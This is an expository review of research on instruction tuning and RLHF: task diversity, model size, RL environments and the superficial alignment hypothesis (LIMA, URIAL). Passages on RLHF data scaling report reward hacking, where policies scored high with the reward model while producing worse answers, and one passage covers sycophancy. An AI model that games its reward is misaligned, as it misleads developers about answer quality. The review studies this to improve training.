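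The same T5 model also benefited from training on reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit a given answer. Training without them lowered its MMLU score with no examples in the prompt from 50.3 to 41.7, while its score on tasks from the training data stayed at 73.8. Reversing a task reuses existing text, so the improvement must have come from the greater variety of tasks.

Iyer and colleagues found less benefit from adding task types. They started with the four largest types and went up to all 93. Scores on held-out types improved when the prompt had no examples, but with five examples the changes were mixed and scores tended to fall. They suggest that the model was already strong at the start because the four largest types contained 673 tasks. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about training sets that have few tasks as well as few types.

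### A controlled experiment

Public datasets differ in length, difficulty and quality, so it is hard to change one kind of variety while keeping everything else fixed. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided this problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* by inventing a task. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model has to apply it to the first match in a longer string. For example, the rule "replace ab with xy" turns "cabab" into "cxyab".

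One study trained small language models from scratch on a million examples each and varied only the number of different rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. It then tested the models on rules that were not in the training data. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, even though they saw thousands of examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules.

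In another version, some input strings did not contain the letters to be replaced, and the model had to return them unchanged. Models trained on only a few rules returned every unfamiliar input unchanged. They got all the strings that needed no replacement right without having learned to replace anything, so a test with many such strings would have overstated their ability.

The rules also had to differ in structure. Zhang and colleagues restricted the strings in the rules to one of three patterns: repeated letters such as "aaabbbccc", repeated groups such as "abcabc", or mirrored groups such as "abccbaabc". Models trained on a single pattern could apply new rules with that pattern but scored zero on less restricted ones. Training on both repeating patterns did not help. Models trained on all three patterns generalised to unrestricted rules if there were enough rules.

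Variety can help less when the training examples are spread unevenly across tasks. When a few rules accounted for most of the examples, models trained on 1,000 rules got much worse, because they effectively saw fewer rules. Models trained on 10,000 or more were hardly affected. This may be one reason to limit how much a large dataset contributes, as Wei and colleagues did for FLAN.

These models had no pretraining, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on a harder task, replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word with a simple cipher. With the number of training examples fixed at 40,000, more distinct instructions again led to better generalisation. With few instructions, the model solved only the cases where there was nothing to replace.

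The threshold of 400 probably doesn't apply to ordinary instruction tuning. The rules are all versions of one operation, so a model that has learned the operation can apply any of them. Ordinary tasks, such as summarising a letter and translating a poem, have much less in common. Performance on natural tasks also rises steadily rather than suddenly. An average over many skills could rise smoothly even if each skill had its own threshold, but none of these experiments tested that.

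### Tasks that users don't ask for

FLAN and T0 each learned from dozens of datasets. To test how useful this training was to its customers, OpenAI trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data and another on about a million from T0's. It kept the version of each that its own reward model scored highest. On customers' requests, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN-trained model's 78% of the time and to the T0-trained model's 79% of the time.

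These figures overstate the effect of the data, because InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's supervised model, trained on only about 13,000 prompts, is a fairer comparison. Contractors still rated it above both of the other models, which did about as well as plain GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. OpenAI attributed the gap to the mismatch between academic tasks and customers' mostly open-ended requests, and also thought the academic inputs were less varied than those of real users.

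This test favored OpenAI's model, since its training prompts and the test requests came from similar sources. The result was reversed on the held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, where Wang and colleagues report that an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on their collection scored 62.0 in ROUGE-L, while InstructGPT, which is 16 times as large, scored 52.1. Part of the gap may come from ROUGE-L itself, which measures overlap with a reference answer that is usually short. T0 scored 32.3, barely more than the 30.2 of a comparable T5 model without instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long task definitions were too different from the prompts T0 was trained on.

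Each training set worked best on requests that resembled it, which the number of tasks does not measure. Training on more tasks can give worse results even on a neutral test. When Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on different collections, it scored 41.4 on MMLU after training on FLAN's 62 datasets, but only 35.6 after training on the roughly 1,600 tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions.

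Longpre and colleagues also trained the model on an equal mixture of all their sources, then left out one source at a time. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied over 1,500 of the tasks, but leaving it out lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points. The score fell by 1.6 points without FLAN's data and by 2.6 without the additional tasks from T0's collection. They therefore caution against expecting further gains from using more than 1,800 tasks without attention to the tasks' quality and diversity. LIMA, a 2023 model, took the emphasis on quality over quantity further, with only 1,000 carefully chosen training examples.

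### Constraints in reinforcement learning

The same question applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Explicit constraints are a good way to study it because a program can check every answer. In 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues wrote 58 new types of constraint for IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on them. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which was trained on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

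Pyatkin and colleagues then wrote 29 further types for training. They took the version of Tülu 3 that had been through DPO and trained it with reinforcement learning on these types and IFEval's. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, and its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%. They also varied the number of types, training on the 29 new ones plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Adding more of IFEval's types raised the IFEval score but made less difference to the IFBench score. They nevertheless conclude that a larger and more varied set helps generalisation.

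Variety within each prompt helped too. Models did better after training on prompts with up to five or six constraints at once, even though the test prompts had no more than three. A model trained on length limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the shorter limits. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

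Leaving constraints on length or keywords out of training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out those on letter case or format hardly changed it. *VerIF* (2025) also found transfer between types of constraint. After reinforcement learning on five types, a model improved on most of IFEval's types, including some it had not been trained on, though the gains were larger on those it had.

This practice made the model worse at ordinary requests. The AlpacaEval win rate of Pyatkin and colleagues' version of Tülu 3 fell from 33.5% before the training to 21.3% after it. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, for example, models with this training tend to prioritize the constraint over the recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for human preference to correct this.

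### Environments in reinforcement learning

For reasoning and work with software tools, developers count environments instead of tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as a prompt template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks the answers. One environment might generate lists of numbers to sort, and another Sudoku puzzles. Each can generate as many problems as needed, so researchers can start with a few environments and add more without running out of examples.

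Zeng and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The more environments each model trained on, the better it did on 50 others. Training one of the strongest 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on all 400 of their environments raised its average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much compute. This comparison is less clear evidence for variety, because the new environments also became harder as the model improved.

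As with instruction tuning, the number of training environments can be misleading. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes combining simple environments into more complex ones. Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. Many environments are also faulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that over 60% of the environments in one collection for command-line tasks had at least one quality problem.

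A large collection doesn't guarantee a large gain either. In *LegoEnv* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,516 environments raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass rate from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps. The pass rate then levelled off, while the reward on the training environments kept rising. None of the improvements was statistically significant. The experiment did not compare different numbers of environments, so it can't show whether fewer would have done as well.

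*LegoEnv* also shows that a gap in the training data can harm a model. Every request in its data called for at least one change, so the models had no examples of when to decline. After supervised training on this data, two weaker models lost five to eight points on a test of recognising when no available tool fits the request, and more environments of the same kind would not have fixed this.

Developers now try to cover many types of work at once. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had a single stage of reinforcement learning on all available environments, from mathematics and software engineering to chat and safety. Its developers also varied the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, so the model would not depend on one design. This is closer to Longpre and colleagues' mixture of prompt formats than to FLAN's rewordings.

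Yet training on a narrow set of problems can have broad effects. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning on questions from the web. Both use automatic checks and start from the base version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on web questions |
|---|---|---|---|
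| MATH500, mathematics | 71.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| HumanEval, programming | 58.5 | 82.9 | 84.2 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 43.4 | 43.4 | 38.9 |
| AlpacaEval, open-ended requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 35.1 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate by nearly 26 points from the base model's 4.3%, and the web questions added only about five more. Supervised training on 5,000 mathematics examples left the win rate at 5.2%, so the training method mattered more here than the subject. A score as low as the base model's is typical of a model that often doesn't answer the request at all. Learning to give a complete answer, which almost any set of problems could teach, may account for much of the increase. Neither set of problems helped on GPQA, which depends more on scientific knowledge.

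## Whether the benefit grows with model size

Adding tasks kept improving large T5 models after the smallest had peaked, so model size seems to affect what post-training can do. The claim that larger models benefit more has at least three readings:

- **Score reading:** after post-training, a larger model scores higher than a smaller one.
- **Zero-shot reading:** a larger model gains more over its own base version when the base version gets only the instruction.
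- **Best-prompt reading:** a larger model gains more over its own base version when the base version gets the best prompt anyone has found for it.

The invented scores below show how these can come apart.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, instruction only | 20 | 30 |
| Base model, best prompt | 35 | 70 |
| After post-training | 45 | 72 |
| Gain over instruction only | 25 | 42 |
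| Gain over best prompt | 10 | 2 |

The large model scores higher after training than the small one, and it also gains more over zero-shot prompting with the bare instruction. By both measures, the benefit grows with model size. It does not grow when measured against the best prompt, because a good prompt already got the large base model to 70.

The score reading is the least informative, since larger base models usually score higher even without post-training. It can also fail when models are trained differently. For example, labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3. The best-prompt reading is the most informative about whether post-training adds ability, but it depends on how hard somebody looked for a prompt. Gains in points also shrink near the top of a scale, because a base model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points.

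### FLAN's size test

Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. They trained on seven task types and held out three, the same split as in their experiment on task types. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models but lowered the average score on the held-out tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

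This supports the zero-shot reading, because the untuned models in the comparison saw no worked examples. The test can't show at what size tuning starts to help rather than harm, because it included no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters. It also doesn't settle the best-prompt reading, because Wei and colleagues did not report how well few-shot prompting worked in the smaller models. At 137 billion parameters, few-shot prompting already matched FLAN on translation and sentiment.

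"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" suggests that learning the roughly 40 training datasets might use up a small model's capacity and leave it worse at new tasks. A larger model would have room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

### Whether small models run out of capacity

Results from T0, a group of models built on T5, count against this explanation. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the same kind of training improved performance on held-out tasks in T0 models with 11 billion and 3 billion parameters. T0 learned from 39 datasets, about as many as in FLAN's size test, so the number of datasets alone can't explain why FLAN's larger 8-billion-parameter model got worse.

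The Flan-T5 models, which Longpre and colleagues trained on up to 1,836 tasks from the Flan Collection, are a harder test of whether capacity is the limit. If it were, small models should have stopped improving early as tasks were added. On held-out exam questions, only T5-Small, with fewer than 100 million parameters, did. T5-Base, with about 250 million, was still improving at the full collection. Capacity may still matter somewhat, since the models got worse on familiar tasks, as described earlier.

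The 3-billion-parameter T5 that Longpre and colleagues trained on FLAN's own data also did much better than guessing on MMLU, scoring 41.4% against 25%. So FLAN's data does not seem to harm every small model. This test was easier in one respect, though, because FLAN's data includes multiple-choice science questions much like MMLU's, while the size test kept such questions out of training.

The experiments differed in several other ways.

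| | FLAN size test | T0 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result in small models | Worse at 8 billion parameters and below | Better at 3 billion | Still improving with more tasks at 250 million |
| Architecture | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Encoder-decoder |
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token | Filling in missing text, then predicting the next token | Same as T0 |
| Training data | About 40 datasets | 39 datasets | Up to 1,836 tasks |
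| Prompts | Ten templates per dataset | About eight per dataset, more varied in length and style | With and without worked examples, some with step-by-step reasoning |
| Held-out test | Three types of task | Four types of task | MMLU exams |

An encoder-decoder model has one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the answer. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-3, processes the input and answer as a single text from left to right. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compared the two designs before and after training on T0's data. Decoder-only models pretrained on next-token prediction performed best before this training, while encoder-decoder models pretrained to fill in missing text performed best afterward. The encoder-decoder models therefore gained more from this training, which probably explains part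 of the disagreement between T0 and FLAN.

Sanh and colleagues thought their more varied prompts might be another reason. FLAN's small models may also have had too little training to benefit, though neither paper tested this. Each training step for T0 used about a million tokens of input, 128 times as many as a step for FLAN.

The Flan Collection was useful for much larger models too. Chung, Hou and colleagues used it to train Flan-PaLM, a decoder-only model with 540 billion parameters, and Longpre and colleagues describe the results as state of the art. But a better training recipe can make up for a large difference in size. With worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4% on MMLU, while Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML scored 47.1%. Comparing scores to judge the effect of size is therefore only safe for models that share a recipe.

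### A gain that disappears with worked examples

In an early Anthropic study of RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy on seven benchmarks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the benefit grew with model size: RLHF lowered the average for small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two larger models did about as well before RLHF as after it.

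Two details may exaggerate the effect of size. The human feedback came mostly from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited them best. The prompts for multiple-choice questions also listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. RLHF on ordinary conversation lowered small code models' scores on HumanEval and raised those of larger ones. But prompting the 52-billion-parameter base model with a couple of code examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

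Larger models also make better use of a prompt. On two coding tests in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a prompt designed to make models helpful, honest and harmless clearly lowered the scores of small models but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Measuring the benefit of training against the pretrained model with its best prompt is therefore a harder test for large models, because this baseline rises along with the trained model's score.

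More recent results vary with the task and the model family. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) generates training instructions for specialist subjects. Its gains over zero-shot baselines in mathematics and graduate-level science shrank as Qwen models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters, the opposite of what the zero-shot reading predicts.

Resistance to a user's false suggestions shows the reverse trend. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models switched to the wrong answer less often, while the switching rate of base models had no significant relationship with size. In models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, instruction tuning had mixed and sometimes harmful effects. Larger base models favoured the correct answer by a wider margin, but this barely changed how often they switched. Instruction tuning seems to have made that wider margin reduce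 switching.

For code, *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models problem by problem. The differences shrank as the models got larger in the DeepSeek-Coder family but stayed significant in most tests of Qwen2.5-Coder. On a benchmark for filling in missing code, the base versions were better at every size. That task resembles completing a text, so the result is consistent with FLAN's poor results on sentence completion.

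### Larger policies and more data in RLHF

The studies above compare a trained model with its base version, but Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, measured only what reinforcement learning adds after supervised training. They trained more than 20 models from the GLM family, with policies and reward models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The reward models learned from human preferences and, for mathematics and code, from labels marking each answer right or wrong.

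Larger policies benefited less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on mathematics, programming and graduate-level science fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. The reward model may have been too small to judge the larger policy's answers well, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policies also started from higher scores and had less room to improve.

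This result suggests that the benefit of reinforcement learning doesn't grow with model size, but it doesn't confirm or rule out any of the three readings. A larger model might gain less from reinforcement learning but still gain more overall, because it gains more from supervised training.

Hou and colleagues also tried to improve the 9-billion-parameter policy by using a larger reward model or sampling more answers to each prompt. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks after training with PPO.

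| Reward model | Answers per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 50.7 |
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, sampling four times as many answers added only 0.1 points. More prompts didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000, but most reasoning scores rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, even though the reward kept rising. They suspect the cause is errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the optimisation methods.

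Gao and colleagues found a similar effect of size in 2022. Trained against the same proxy reward model, a policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion. Both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that quality peaked earlier in larger policies. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using language models as judges and an online form of DPO that compares answers the policy generates during training. With a judge that reasoned before choosing, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. This doesn't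 necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because a larger policy may change more in each step.

Larger policies reached higher ratings with a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered without reasoning, which supports the score reading. On an Elo scale, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 1645 over its five best checkpoints and the 4-billion-parameter policy 1467. A gap of 178 points normally means the higher-rated model wins about 74% of comparisons. Replacing the judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the smaller policy's rating to 1630, nearly as much as doubling the policy's size did.

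These ratings came from a single 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and high ratings didn't guarantee variety. When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The ratings also measure the policies after training rather than how much each one improved, so they don't conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance examined why extra data helps so little. They used models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters and a set of one million prompts. Adding five million new prompts did not improve performance, which peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined.

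The reward model scored about 90% of the answers to the new prompts above the reference answers. The researchers read these answers and found that many were worse and had scored well through reward hacking. They therefore kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores, which were harder and less open to hacking. They also trained on code first, then added mathematics and later other tasks. The table compares this recipe with ordinary RLHF on the original million prompts.

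| Model and test set | Ordinary RLHF | Selected prompts, code and mathematics first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters, original test | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| 150 billion parameters, original test | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| 25 billion parameters, harder test | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
| 150 billion parameters, harder test | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |

The improvement was about the same at both sizes. It was arguably a little more impressive in the larger model, because the researchers selected the prompts using only the smaller one. Human evaluators also preferred the new recipe, rating the larger model 67.6 overall with it and 64.4 with ordinary RLHF. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse.

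Shen and colleagues' results suggest that some of the diminishing returns Hou and colleagues saw came from the choice of prompts and the quality of the reward. But because Shen and colleagues compared two ways of doing RLHF, their results can't show whether RLHF as a whole helps larger models more.

### Base and tuned models compared in 2026

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared published base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. "Instruction-tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pretraining. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH-500. Each cell below gives the base model's pass@20 in percent, then the tuned model's.

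| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K, eight worked examples | GSM8K, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 29.0 / 67.2 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 56.7 / 61.9 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 72.0 / 86.2 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 86.5 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 88.8 / 78.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 97.7 / 67.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 52.6 / 59.8 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 90.8 / 58.2 |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 93.8 / 94.2 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 67.6 |

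Post-training raised the small Llama model's score on MATH-500 by 38.2 points and the large one's by only 7.2. On GSM8K with eight worked examples, it raised the small model's score by 7.4 points and lowered the large one's by 3.9. Kimi K2's score on MATH-500 barely changed, but its base version was already within 6.2 points of a perfect score.

These results depend heavily on the number of attempts. With pass@20, a model that solves a problem on 15% of independent attempts would pass 96% of the time. But the base models' attempts were more varied than the tuned models'. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues began each answer with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens, then always took the most likely token. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a token that was twice as likely as another about a million times as likely. The tuned models' 20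 answers would therefore have been almost the same, so their pass@20 was close to their pass@1.

This gave the base models a large advantage. The 70-billion-parameter base model may have led on GSM8K only because its 20 attempts were more varied than the post-trained model's. The small Llama model's gain on MATH-500 is more convincing, because post-training raised its score by 38 points even though the comparison favored the base model.

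The eight worked examples show the base model what form of answer to give, which brings the comparison closer to the best-prompt reading. They also reveal a problem with the zero-shot results. The tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 67.0% without examples and 97.4% with them. It could evidently do the mathematics, so the lower zero-shot score probably reflects how it presented its answers. Munjal and colleagues required tuned models to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text.

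The results also depend on the grader. With a second automatic grader, the small Llama model's gain on MATH-500 was 30.6 points instead of 38.2, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's loss was 0.8 points instead of 10.8, and Kimi K2's small gain became an equally small loss.

Munjal and colleagues also report that base models usually did better on a medical calculation benchmark. These results deserve less weight because, without worked examples, the base versions of SmolLM3 and the small Llama model have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which looks like a mistake in the data.

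On the whole, this comparison counts against the best-prompt reading, since the gains with worked examples did not grow with model size. But it can't show that post-training harms large models. A fairer test would use the same sampling method for both versions and choose the best temperature for each.

### Dividing the gain between size and data

Developers want to know how much of a model's improvement comes from its size and how much from the variety of its training tasks, but there may be no single answer, even with perfect measurements. Suppose researchers train a small model and a large one, each once on few tasks and once on many, and the results are these invented scores.

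| | Few tasks | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 36 |
| Large model | 40 | 56 |

Moving from the small model with few tasks to the large model with many adds 26 points. If we increase the size first, size adds 10 points and the extra tasks add 16. If we add the tasks first, they add 6 points and size adds 20. Averaging the two orders gives 15 points to size and 11 to tasks, but this split is only a convention, because the extra tasks help the large model more than the small one and part of the gain therefore comes from increasing both. The rough exchange rate between tasks and parameters given earlier avoids this problem only by assuming that the two effects add up.

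Wei and colleagues varied model size in one experiment and the number of task types in another, so their results don't show how the two interact. Longpre and colleagues came closest to a full grid, training five sizes of T5 on eight sets of tasks. But their larger sets also contained more types of task, and T5 stops at 11 billion parameters. They also didn't compare each trained model with its base version given the best prompt, so their results don't test the best-prompt reading.

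Comparisons of published models are even harder to interpret, because developers often change the pretraining data, the post-training data and the number of training stages along with the size. The small Llama model's large gain on MATH-500 could come from its size, from mathematics in its post-training data, or from a base model that was unusually bad at presenting answers.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain models of several sizes on the same text, then separately vary the number of tasks, the types of task and the number of examples. Researchers would also have to search equally hard for the best prompt at every size and tune the training settings for each model, since settings that suit a large model may make a small one perform worse. Testing five sizes with five numbers of tasks and three random repeats would take 75 training runs, even without varying the task types or the number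 of examples.

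## The case that post-training reveals abilities the model already has

With worked examples in the prompt, a large base model often performs nearly as well as its tuned version, which suggests that the base model could already do much of what post-training seems to add. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (training a base model to act as an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution here is one part of all the text a model can produce, such as the part that reads like helpful answers.

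The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining.
2. Tuning selects the format and style in which it answers people.
3. A small set of good examples should therefore be enough to tune it.

### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues tested the conclusion. They trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with the ordinary supervised loss and no reinforcement learning. The examples included 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The researchers wrote the other 200. They wanted varied requests, all answered in the style of a helpful assistant.

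The model got worse at predicting unseen answers while the answers it wrote improved, as also happened in InstructGPT's supervised stage. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 requests held out from training.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with other models' on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4, whose answer they preferred the other 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's answers and judged that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent.

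They also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Using up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the grade, but filtering poor answers out of the training data raised it by half a point. A helpfulness grade may miss improvements in accuracy, so more data might still help with tasks such as mathematics.

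### Why a small training set is weak evidence

If the two premises are true, a few examples should be enough. But a few examples could also be enough because a large pretrained model learns new things quickly. A good cook can learn to make tiramisu from one short recipe, so needing only a short recipe doesn't show that the cook already knew how.

LIMA was first fine-tuned on 1,000 single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. They took this as evidence that the ability to hold a conversation came from pretraining and needed only a little supervision to bring it out. The first version's success on 27 turns, with no dialogues in its fine-tuning data, supports this view. But the improvement could equally mean that the 30 dialogues taught the model something new.

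Comparing LIMA with other assistants doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning either, because LIMA and GPT-4 have different base models. People may also prefer an answer for its style, as they did with the smallest InstructGPT model, even when it comes from a model with less knowledge.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis leaves terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and proposes a formal definition of the hypothesis. It adds that supporters have relied on different kinds of evidence: that it is enough to provide a few examples, change a few parameters, or use only a prompt.

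Stronger evidence would show that the base model already has the ability, or that the ability appears after training that contains no information about it. The sycophancy experiment described earlier is a small example of the first kind, because post-training strengthened attention heads that already served the same function in the base model.

### Which token choices change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and tuned models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far. The base model ranked the chat model's next token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

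The words that carried the information were mostly the base model's first choices too. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, these included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. The tokens outside the base model's top three mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". The models differed most at the beginning of an answer and less as it went on. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

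This supports the premise that tuning selects a style, but less strongly than one might think from the percentages. At every position, the base model continued a text that the chat model had already started well, so it never had to decide to answer or write an answer on its own. A disagreement rate of 22.3% also amounts to about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

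### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues then had base models write whole answers, using a prompt they called URIAL. The prompt is about 1,000 tokens long and describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three example requests with answers. The example answers have a friendly opening, a detailed list where appropriate and a short summary. One declines to help someone torture a friend who stole money and offers constructive advice instead.

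Language models graded the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table shows the averages.

| Base model | Request only | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With URIAL, which leaves the weights unchanged, the two stronger base models scored slightly higher than their tuned versions. Llama-2-7B's grade for factual accuracy rose from 3.14 to 4.16, and three fixed examples could hardly have supplied the facts for hundreds of different requests. This is better evidence than LIMA's that the knowledge was already in the base models.

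The style of the examples mattered a great deal. With ordinary examples and plain answers, Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18. That fits the hypothesis, but the grading models may also have given higher scores for style.

Tuning sometimes seemed to hide knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly said it had become Meta, while the tuned version denied any change. But all the open models, tuned or not, did clearly worse than OpenAI's on mathematics and code, and Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for tasks such as coding.

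### Training on answers alone

URIAL's examples still show a base model how requests and answers go together. Hewitt and colleagues removed that information by training Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with the requests left blank, using the version of the dataset that includes the 30 dialogues. Against a model trained normally on the same data, the answers-only model won 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model.

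Some answers might have revealed the missing request by repeating it. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA's answers begin this way. They removed most of the repetition and trained another base model, OLMo-7B, on what was left. Its win rate was 43.3%, compared with 43.7% before the change.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompts. When they gave Mistral-7B URIAL's three example answers without their questions, it scored 6.94 out of 10 on MT-Bench's opening questions, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with both. Attaching the answers to the wrong questions lowered the score to 5.04. Including the correct questions helped more when there were more examples. With six, it raised Mistral-7B's score from 7.02 to 7.43 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 6.98 to 7.81.

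Hewitt and colleagues' explanation is that the base model can already match requests with suitable answers. To test this, they took pairs of requests from Alpaca's training data and checked how often a model gave a request's own answer a higher probability than the other request's answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Before tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
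| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking. The test probably understates the models' abilities, because it compares the probabilities of whole answers, and a short answer to the wrong request can be more probable than a long answer to the right one.

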